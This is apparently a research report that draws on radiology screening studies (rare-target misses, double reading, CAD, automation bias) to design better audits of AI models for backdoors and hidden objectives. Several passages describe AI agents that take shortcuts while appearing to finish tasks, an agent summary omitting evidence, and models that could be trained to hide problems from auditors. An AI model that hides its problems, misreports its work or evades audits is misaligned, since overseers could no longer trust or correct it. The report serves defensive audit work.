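Duijm and colleagues provide some evidence that adding readers with different training helps. When any reader could recall a patient, adding a second radiologist raised the number of cancers found by 38, while adding two radiographers instead raised it by 87. But training may not explain the whole difference, because there were two radiographers and they recalled patients more readily. One radiologist with two radiographers raised roughly 550 more false alarms than two radiologists did.

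A different tool won't remove the prevalence effect, because both auditors will still be looking for something rare. Searching in pairs did not remove it in Wolfe's experiments either.

### Blinding and arbitration in an audit

The second auditor should not see what the first one flagged, dismissed or wrote until both have recorded their findings. The software should also hide which entries the first auditor opened, because that alone suggests where to look. Concealing the first auditor's name would also help, especially if that person is senior. The Dutch result is the more worrying of the two because copying a colleague's verdict that nothing is wrong can leave a problem undiscovered, while copying a flag wastes an experiment.

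Whoever commissions the audit should decide beforehand how to settle disagreements. Otherwise, people who want to release the model could choose the rule, or the arbiter, after they know what is at stake.

The lenient rule is a sensible default for suspicious entries. Either auditor could order an experiment, and the result would often settle the question better than a third opinion. The team needs an arbiter when the auditors have flagged more entries than anyone can test, or when they disagree about what an experiment means. The arbiter should not be responsible for the release date and should judge each entry without knowing who flagged it. Arbitration would have lowered the Dutch programme's sensitivity by about seven points, so the team should keep a list of everything the arbiter dismisses and test a random sample of it.

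### When a second audit is worth the cost

A second reading of a mammogram is quick and cheap. The European Commission cites average reading times of 33 to 48 seconds, and Coolen and colleagues estimate that radiologists account for less than a tenth of the 66-euro cost of a Dutch screening examination. An audit takes much longer and costs much more. Two of the successful teams in the hidden-objective game needed 10 and 31 researcher-hours. Few people have the skills, so a second auditor for one model will often have to be taken off the audit of another.

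Suppose 100 models each hide one problem, auditors miss 30 per cent of problems, and two auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.5. An organisation with enough staff for 100 audits finds 70 problems if it audits every model once, but about 40 if it audits 50 models twice. A first audit finds 0.7 problems on average, and a second adds about 0.1. Even if a different tool lowers the correlation to 0.25, the second audit adds less than 0.16.

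An organisation should therefore audit every model once before it audits any twice, unless a miss in one model would do several times as much harm as a miss in another. That exception may be common, because a developer's most capable model could easily be that much more dangerous than its smaller ones. Within an audit, a second person should likewise read the few transcripts or feature lists that matter most, and perhaps a random sample of the others.

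Second auditors may also add more than second radiologists do. The European panel notes that double reading helps most when readers are not highly experienced. English screening readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and no auditor of AI models has had comparable practice.

Some of the extra staff could be trainees. De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first reader's opinion so they can learn from it. But a trainee who has already seen that opinion is a poor check on it, so trainee auditors should record their own findings first. An AI agent would cost even less as a second reader, and the next section covers that option.

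## Does software that marks or sorts suspicious cases reduce misses?

In the late 1990s, radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious places on a mammogram for them to check. Large studies of everyday screening found that it helped little or not at all. A recent Swedish trial had better results with newer software, which also determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

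### The first generation of CAD

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected mammograms. The standard procedure was for radiologists to read the mammogram without help, then turn on the software's marks and look again before deciding.

The spread of computer-aided detection (CAD) is weak evidence that it worked, because insurers paid extra for its use. Radiologists used CAD for less than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay extra for it in 2002. By 2012, 83 per cent of the screening mammograms in a large research network were digital and read with CAD. *Computer-Aided Detection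 for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) puts the extra payment at about $7 per image from Medicare and more than $20 from private insurers.

Seven of 43 facilities in three American states introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, which could easily be chance because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. Specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, which is very unlikely to be chance. The biopsy rate rose by 20 per cent, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. By the formulas from the first section, d' stayed at about 2.1 while c fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the radiologists recalled women more readily but were no better at telling which of them had cancer. In an adjusted comparison of all 43 facilities, accuracy was lower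 with CAD (an area under the ROC curve of 0.87) than without it (0.92).

Lehman and colleagues studied a far larger set of 625,625 digital mammograms, which 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without it. Specificity was about 91.5 per cent and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, whether or not they used CAD. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without it. The researchers advise caution about this last result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate.

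False marks probably explain much of the disappointment. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. In a small study that Masud and colleagues describe, five radiologists read 267 cases with CAD. The marks added 19 per cent to their reading time and changed their conclusion in five cases.

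One large trial of the older software had more favourable results. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), which included 31,057 women at three English centres, most had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person with CAD. The pairs found 199 of 227 cancers and the single readers with CAD found 198, although the single readers recalled slightly more women (3.9 versus 3.4 per cent). The trial did not test single readers without CAD, so it is unclear how much the software contributed.

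### What a mark does to the rest of the image

CAD may fail to help because people search less carefully where it has made no mark. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested this with people who had no medical training. The researchers pasted cancers into 2 per cent of a long series of normal mammograms. Of the images with a cancer, 60 per cent had a red box around it, 20 per cent had a box in the wrong place and 20 per cent had no box. Participants knew that the box could be wrong or missing.

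In one version, participants looked for a single cancer they had learned to recognise. In a harder version, they looked for any of eight masses, four of them cancerous.

| Cancers missed | One known cancer | Eight possible masses |
|---|---|---|
| No software (separate group) | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Software, box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Software, box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Software, no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |
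| Software, all images with cancer | 11.5% | 9.9% |

The last row is an average, weighted by how often each kind of image appeared. Correct boxes helped in both versions, but in the easier version people missed so many of the cancers without a correct box that the benefit disappeared. Kunar and colleagues call this over-reliance.

The harder version looks better for the software, because people using it missed half as many cancers overall and no more of the unmarked ones. But they also reported a mass in about 36 per cent of the clean images, compared with 13 per cent in the group without software, so much of the improvement could come from a greater willingness to report masses. When the box was in the wrong place and people detected a cancer outside it, they correctly called it cancer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when there was no box.

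These comparisons use different groups of 24 people, and the groups with software searched 5,000 images while the others searched 1,000. Boredom may explain some of the misses that the software seems to cause in the table.

### A message instead of a mark

People may neglect the rest of the image only because a bright red box attracts the eye. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a written message beside the mammogram. The 152 participants, again without medical training, each read 300 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 clean images. Some participants saw the message "Cancer Present" beside flagged images, and others saw "Cancer Likely". Unflagged images had either no message or an all-clear such as "Cancer Absent".

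Participants still missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms when it had flagged an image without cancer, so the eye-catching box is not the only cause. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it automation bias.

The difference in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger when every image had a message. Participants missed the fewest cancers overall when they saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the rest, and they did not raise more false alarms. Telling people that an image is clear seems to do more harm than showing no message, and vaguer wording did not make people more accurate. However, unlike the other groups, participants who saw "Cancer Likely" only on flagged images missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar have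 no explanation for this. They also had no group without software, so we don't know whether any of the four messages was better than none.

### Radiologists follow wrong suggestions too

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists would overrule wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and gave them a suggested rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

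| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These error rates are not miss rates, because a radiologist can choose the wrong BI-RADS category and still recall the patient. The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison, and ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

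Very experienced readers did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, compared with 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent of readings both with and without AI. But each figure comes from only 30 readings. Rejecting a false mark is also easier than noticing something the AI missed, because the mark shows the reader where to look.

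Teaching people about AI may not be enough to stop them from over-relying on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct information from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. It is understandable in a radiologist who has dismissed several thousand false CAD marks.

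### The MASAI trial

The best evidence in favour of software comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme. An AI program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, about 90 per cent of them, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious places on mammograms that scored 8 or more. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

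Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final result for 105,915 women:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis, which Sánchez summarises, found that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. The AI group required 44 per cent less reading work.

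The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. It did so, but it did not show that AI reduces them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (confidence interval 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more).

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it overstates how many misses the AI prevented. The rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 265 in the control group, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. The AI group thus had about 75 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find, so most of the extra ones would probably not have surfaced before the next screening.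 It is unclear how many of them mattered, as with the extra cancers that a second reader finds. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, so the extra detections were not mainly of the mildest kind. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

Other programmes also report finding more cancers with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

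### What changed between CAD and MASAI

In the American facilities, CAD changed the radiologists' criterion but not d'. In MASAI, sensitivity was higher at the same specificity, which corresponds to an increase in d' from 2.8 to 3.0. The newer software therefore seems to have helped the screening programme discriminate better, though the doubt about the extra cancers remains.

Accuracy may be one reason. Early CAD put up to four marks on the average screening mammogram, nearly all of them false. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the program used in MASAI as correctly classifying most cancers that screening finds and about half of interval cancers. The second figure is more promising because radiologists had cleared the mammograms of patients with interval cancers.

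The software was also used differently, to allocate the second radiologist's time, and it marked only the mammograms with higher scores. Sorting may reduce misses by changing how common cancer is among the cases a radiologist reads. About 8 women in every 1,000 in the AI group had cancer. If 80 per cent of these cancers were among the tenth of mammograms that scored 10, prevalence would be about 64 per 1,000 in that group and under 2 per 1,000 in the rest. Radiologists who see a score of 10 have good reason to search longer and recall more readily, which should weaken the prevalence effect where most of the cancers are. By the same reasoning, we would expect them to miss more of the few cancers in mammograms with low scores.

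MASAI can't separate these explanations, because the AI group received the sorting, the scores and the marks together. A trial with more groups could hide the scores from some radiologists and the marks from others. The older English trial suggests that the job given to the software matters, since one reader with inaccurate CAD found as many cancers as two readers without it.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD suggests that accurate software can help without marking anything. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than ordinary double reading. The software's accuracy and its role probably both contributed to MASAI's result, but how much each contributed is unknown.

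### Labels, scores and agents in an audit

Auditors of AI models get similar help from software, most often a label beside a feature. These labels resemble the message that appeared on every mammogram in Patterson and Kunar's study. A label such as "deception" attracts attention, while one such as "list punctuation" suggests that the feature is harmless. If auditors respond as those participants did, the harmless-sounding labels are the bigger danger, especially since some labels are wrong. The previous section's proposal to hide labels from a second auditor could therefore extend to the first. The software would show each label only after the auditor had written down what the feature seems to respond to.

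An anomaly score measures how unusual a feature's activity or a transcript is. Auditors can use it to choose what gets a careful reading, much as the risk score was used in MASAI. But a radiologist in MASAI still read every low-scoring mammogram, while an audit may have thousands of low-scoring entries that nobody will open.

An auditing agent can do more damage because it delivers conclusions. An auditor who reads the agent's report before looking at the model starts with a suggested answer in view, as Dratsch's radiologists did. Such suggestions can also influence AI agents. In AuditBench, agents pursued problems that another automated auditor had flagged. If the agent also summarises what it found, the summary can leave out evidence, as happened in the saboteur audit.

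Audits may also gain less from AI help than screening does. Sánchez concludes that AI has helped clinicians in bounded detection tasks, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy, but not in open-ended diagnosis. The evidence on diagnosis is a single randomised trial using written cases, in which physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Deciding whether a feature list contains something odd is mostly detection, but working out what it means is closer to diagnosis, and even an accurate agent won't help much there if the auditor can't tell when to believe it.

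### Three roles, and what happens when the machine is wrong

A marking tool flags suspicious items while the auditor reads. If it flags something harmless, the auditor loses time and may misjudge other material. If it fails to flag a real problem, the auditor is less likely to find it than without the tool.

When an agent serves as an independent reader, the auditor sees its verdict only after recording their own. A problem the agent misses is therefore no harder for the auditor to find than it would be without the agent. Checking a false flag takes an experiment or some of an arbiter's time, and an agent that flags hundreds of harmless entries will soon require more of both than the audit has.

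A sorter determines which cases get human attention. Its false flags do fairly little harm, because each one leads only to an unnecessary reading. But a case with a problem the sorter misses gets fewer readers or none, and if nobody reads it, the audit can't reveal the mistake. Anthropic's September 2026 audit used Claude partly in this role, since people reviewed clusters of findings that Claude had selected and grouped. Such reviewers can reject a false finding but can't notice one that was left out of what they were given.

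An invented example shows how much a tool's role can matter. Suppose a tool flags 70 of 100 problems. An auditor working without the tool would also find 70, of which the tool flags 55 and misses 15.

| Role of the tool | Found among the 70 it flags | Found among the 30 it passes | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Marker | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Independent reader, with every flag tested | 70 | 15 | 85 |
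| Sorter, one auditor reads only what it flags | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Sorter, two auditors read what it flags and one reads the rest | 67 | 12 | 79 |

The figures assume that auditors are more likely to find a problem when it is flagged and slightly less likely when it isn't. The marker would be worse than no tool if an auditor using it found fewer than 7 of the 30 unflagged problems. The independent reader performs best because somebody tests every flag, which is practical only when there are few false flags.

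Auditors should therefore use a tool as an independent reader whenever they can read the whole case themselves. When transcripts are too long for that, they need a tool to sort them, but someone should still read some of what it clears.

### Record the human judgement first

The auditor should write down which entries look suspicious, and why, before seeing any flags or scores. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people detected more cancers when they first read the mammogram without CAD and then switched it on than when they saw its marks from the start.

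In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read mammograms without AI and then again with it. They changed 9.7 per cent of their classifications, and their sensitivity rose from 72.0 to 82.3 per cent without more false alarms. Accuracy was measured against expert opinion rather than confirmed cancer, and some of the gain may have come from looking twice.

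Having readers search before they see the software's marks can't be sufficient, because this was already the standard procedure for computer-aided detection (CAD) when the large American studies found no benefit. A radiologist who knows that marks are coming may not search very hard beforehand. Audit software should lock the auditor's first list, so that others can later check it as a complete judgement, and record any changes separately.

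Auditors should also find it easier to add a flag than to remove one after seeing the software's output. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that when readers revised their decisions with AI advice, they wrongly dismissed more cancers than they newly detected. An auditor who has flagged an entry should have to run an experiment before removing the flag, even if the software labels the entry harmless.

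### Check a sample of what the machine passed

People who read only the cases that sorting software flags can learn its false-alarm rate but not its miss rate. To estimate the miss rate, they also have to read a random sample of the cases it didn't flag.

Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts, and auditors confirm a problem in 40 of them. They then read 300 of the other 9,000 at random and find 2 more problems. That rate suggests about 60 problems in all 9,000 unflagged transcripts, so the tool would have missed about 60 per cent of the total. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only 2 finds, and the true number of missed problems could be anywhere from about 7 to 215. A larger sample would narrow the range, but the estimate would still be too low if the auditors overlooked problems in the sample.

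Auditors would probably overlook some problems in transcripts that a machine has passed, because they expect to find nothing there. An audit should therefore mix a sample of these transcripts with flagged ones and hide the scores, so that the auditors can't tell which are which. Planting some problems in the mixture would show how many the auditors miss.

### Publish miss rates by type of problem

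A tool can find one kind of target and miss another, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. Early CAD was good at marking calcifications, which often indicate ductal carcinoma in situ. Lehman and colleagues found that with CAD, radiologists detected 1.2 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 women, compared with 0.9 without it. For invasive cancers, which are more dangerous, the rates were 2.9 with CAD and 3.0 without.

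The makers of an audit tool should report separate miss rates for backdoors, hidden objectives and deceptive habits, and for each training method that produced the problems. They can measure these rates by planting problems, but should say that natural ones may be harder to find. They should also repeat the tests whenever they change the tool or apply it to a new kind of model.

Publishing the rates may reduce over-reliance directly. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on CAD when the researchers described it as more fallible. An auditor who reads a specific warning, such as "this tool misses half of all backdoors", also learns what to search for without the tool's help, which they could not learn from the word "likely".

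Auditors need some practice without the tool if they are to act on such a warning. In a study that Sánchez cites, after doctors began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of their unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop. But if auditors lose skill through relying on tools, they will become worse at finding the problems that their tools miss. Doing a regular share of audits without the tool would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided detection is declining.

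## Where does the comparison with radiology hold, and where does it fail?

Nobody has measured how often auditors miss rare problems on activation displays, so the predictions so far depend on auditors making the same mistakes as radiologists. That is a reasonable assumption if the mistakes come from how people search and judge in general, but less so if they come from something particular to X-rays or to how radiologists train and work.

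### Luggage, cells and forged documents

Airport security officers also search X-rays, but for objects that anyone can recognise. Jeremy Wolfe and others asked officers to look for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Officers were better at finding them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

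Researchers showed photographs of cells to two groups of cytologists who screen for cervical cancer by examining cells under a microscope. A group in Boston missed 17 per cent of the abnormal photographs when half of all the photographs showed an abnormality, and 30 per cent when only 2 or 5 per cent did. A group in South Wales, who also had to mark where the abnormality was, missed 27 and 42 per cent respectively. The two groups saw different photographs, so we can't compare their skill, but their miss rates rose by a similar amount when abnormalities were rare.

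The effect of rarity also appears in tasks that involve little searching. In *You shall not pass*, people who compared pairs of faces to detect fake identity documents missed a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers missed a larger share of road hazards when hazards were rare.

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the shift in criterion when targets were rare did not reliably differ between medical images, simulated baggage, everyday objects and letters. They calculate that a new study should find a shift towards strictness between 0.1 and 3.5 standard deviations. If audits resemble these tasks, auditors will almost certainly become stricter when targets are rare, but the change could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

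People may miss rare targets even when they often find others. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that half the bags in the airport game described earlier contained something illegal, yet players missed most of the rarest items. Mitroff and Biggs found in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that detection in the game followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same amount. An auditor who regularly finds flattery could therefore still be poor at finding backdoors.

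### Checking grades and answers

Auditors mostly read text and judge conclusions that another person or a machine has reached. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on a task of this kind. Each teacher reviewed a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's work. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so it was easy to see that the fair grade was 8 in one version of the task and 2 in the other. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI system.

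A teacher who accepted the suggestion would be three points away from the fair grade. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were 1.4 points away on average if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as AI-generated. After statistical adjustment, the AI label made the remaining error 22 per cent larger. When the suggestion was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, which was no clear difference.

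Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted the harsh AI grade because they considered the AI competent. This is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. It may matter more to auditors that teachers stayed far from the fair grade whichever label they saw, even though they had the correct answers in front of them. The suggested grade probably influenced them, but the experiment had no group without a suggestion to compare them with.

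If a harsh grade is like an AI agent's report of a problem, auditors may be slower to overrule an agent's false alarm than a colleague's. A lenient grade is more like an all-clear, and the teachers did not trust the AI more than a colleague when the grade was lenient. But the people who read mammograms with all-clear messages missed more cancers, so auditors may not question an agent that finds nothing.

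### Research that confirms a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people judging answers from a model with more knowledge than they had. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

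The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This was still true of a group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants took confirmation of any detail in the model's answer as support for its conclusion. An auditor who expects a model to be safe could do something similar, finding correct, harmless explanations for one feature after another without testing whether the model is safe.

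The participants' research had some value, because they moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But they were right only 73 to 74 per cent of the time, and could have scored 75 per cent by accepting every answer. Ten other people who worked without AI averaged 73 per cent, and two of them did better than all 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. This comparison group is very small, but its results don't suggest that seeing GPT-4's answer first helped.

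In another experiment, 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group did better than the other half on questions the model had got wrong, although its overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Auditors could likewise write the best arguments for and against the claim that a model is hiding something before they reach a verdict.

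People sometimes trust machines too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. Auditors could easily do the same. If an auditor and an agent read the same misleading feature label, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one opinion.

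### Knowing what normal looks like

Radiologists learn normal anatomy before they look for disease, and then read thousands of cases a year. Healthy breasts vary, but within limits that an experienced reader knows. Auditors have no comparable knowledge of what is normal in a model. Researchers have started to compile reference atlases of features, but a new model learns its own features, and features that look suspicious can be active in a sound model.

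In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical professionals classified 80 per cent of blood cells correctly, compared with 68 per cent for novices who had passed a short training course. The professionals' threshold for calling a cell cancerous also shifted less when cancerous cells became rare. Auditors are closer to the novices, so they will probably miss more problems than radiologists would at the same false-alarm rate.

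### Learning from mistakes

Radiologists learn of many of their mistakes from biopsies and interval cancers, while auditors seldom learn what they missed. Airport screeners have a difficulty similar to the auditors'. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, real threats are so rare that screeners would get little feedback without the fictional ones that software adds to the images.

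The lack of feedback should slow learning, but it could also weaken the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with feedback after every display may overestimate the effect of rarity in real work. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions and became stricter about rare targets only when they had feedback.

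Without feedback, people tend to keep the criterion they started with. In the blood-cell study, some participants first had feedback while cancerous cells became rare. They then judged a new series without feedback and stayed strict throughout, even though half the cells were cancerous. Professionals who began without feedback were also strict from the start, perhaps because of their clinical experience.

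An auditor trained on auditing games may at first be readier to report problems, because nearly every model in those games has one. Months of sound models and failed follow-up experiments could then make the same auditor more reluctant to report problems. The net effect of poor feedback about misses is impossible to predict and may change over an auditor's career.

### What never reaches the screen

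A screening mammogram shows the same standard views of every woman, and all of them fit on a screen. An auditor has to choose which inputs, network layers and features to examine. Many misses will therefore involve things the auditor never looked at, such as the model's response to an input containing a backdoor's trigger. These misses don't fit any of the three classes that researchers found by tracking radiologists' eyes, because there was nothing on the screen to see. This difference should make misses much more common than in radiology, and more careful reading can't prevent the misses it causes.

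To settle a doubt, an auditor can run a model a hundred more times and change the input each time, whereas a radiologist can't take a hundred more X-rays of a patient. This advantage should reduce decision errors about features the auditor has already noticed.

### Seconds and days

A radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram in less than a minute, while an auditor may work on a single model for hours or days. The extra time lets auditors return to a doubtful entry, ask a colleague or run an experiment. But it also gives them more time to become convinced of a wrong idea, as happened when Recchia's participants researched GPT-4's answers. It is therefore hard to say whether longer work leads to more or fewer misses.

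How well the comparison holds probably depends on the decision. An auditor decides within seconds whether to open a feature, and may do so hundreds of times a day, so the experiments on rare targets should apply fairly well. Auditors reach a verdict on the whole model after days of work and discussion, so the main danger there is more likely to be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

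Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators can be biased before they see any evidence. They may expect a model that is competent at most things to be trustworthy as well, and their employer may prefer a favourable result. A radiologist similarly expects most patients to be healthy. But an evaluator who trusts a model may also believe what it says about itself, and a radiologist looking for a tumour faces no equivalent risk.

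### A target that might hide

Tumours don't adapt to the people who look for them, but training might make a model's problems harder to find, for instance if developers repeatedly trained it against audit results and kept the versions in which auditors found no problems. Smuggling is a closer comparison in this respect, because smugglers learn what screeners look for.

If a model hid what auditors were looking for, they would miss more, and old miss rates would be a poor guide to new models. Hiding could also defeat methods that work today. In Recchia's first experiment, participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that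 was good at deception.

### Paying people to find nothing

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI improves, people become harder to motivate to check its work. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, checking takes effort even when errors are very rare, so the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company might reasonably abandon human checking and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

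Suppose, for example, that checking an AI's output properly takes effort that a reviewer values at $20. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus whenever no error gets through. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who never checks still earns the bonus 90 per cent of the time. Checking raises that chance by at most ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $200 to make checking worth the effort. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the bonus must be at least $20,000, and a reviewer who never checks earns it 99.9 per cent of the time.

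Employers would have the same difficulty with audits, since a careless audit of a sound model produces the same report as a careful one. Screening programmes can at least count interval cancers. We should therefore expect auditors to miss a larger share of problems as models become safer, unless employers find another way to reward careful work. They could still miss fewer problems in total. If problems became ten times rarer and the miss rate doubled, auditors would miss a fifth as many as before.

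### When AI agents do the looking

AI agents already do much of the reading in audits and may soon do nearly all of it. For long feature lists, the limits of human perception may well stop mattering, because an agent can open every entry instead of stopping early as a person might. But agents make mistakes too. In AuditBench they often had the right evidence and misinterpreted it, and Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models.

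People still have to decide whether to believe an agent's report. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A reviewer who sees only the final result may miss this. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

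As agents take over the reading, radiology's evidence on eye movements will matter less to human auditors, and its evidence on how doctors respond to a machine's suggestions will matter more. The experiments with teachers and freelancers will also matter more, because both groups started from a conclusion someone else had given them.

### How well each effect should transfer

The ratings below are judgements about whether auditors will show the same effect, since radiology's figures are a poor guide to its size.

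| Effect | Expected transfer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People miss more targets when targets are rare | Good for entries on a display, moderate for whole models | Experts and lay people show it in many kinds of inspection. It may be weaker without feedback, and auditors judge too few models to learn from experience how rare bad ones are. |
| Finding one problem makes the next easier to miss | Moderate | Lay people show it outside radiology, and audits have no clear end point, which encourages early stopping. But some studies of radiologists found no loss of accuracy, and nobody has tested it on auditors. |
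| A second reader finds some of what the first missed | Good in principle, poor for the size of the gain | Any two people who make partly different mistakes will benefit. Auditors who choose different inputs may gain more than radiologists do, while auditors who share a flawed tool may gain less. |
| Machine marks and suggestions influence what people find | Good for the risk of following wrong suggestions, poor for the benefit of correct ones | Lay people, radiologists and teachers have all followed wrong suggestions, though radiologists sometimes give AI too little weight. The benefit depends on how accurate the tool is and how auditors use it. |

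## What does an audit that finds nothing show?

If most models are sound, most audits will find nothing, and people will base decisions on those results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, claims that unnoticed misalignment that is severe and pervasive is unlikely, given the company's alignment assessment. The strength of such a claim depends on the assessment's sensitivity.

### Before and after a clean report

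Suppose that 5 per cent of models have a hidden problem, and that an audit has a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Of 1,000 models, 50 have a problem, and the audit flags 35 of them and passes 15. It also flags 190 of the 950 models without a problem and passes 760. Of the 775 models that pass, 15 have a problem, so a pass lowers the chance of a problem from 5 to about 1.9 per cent. Of the 225 that are flagged, 35 have a problem, so a flag raises the chance from 5 to about 16 per cent.

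This is an application of Bayes' rule, which is shortest when written in odds:

odds after a clean report = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

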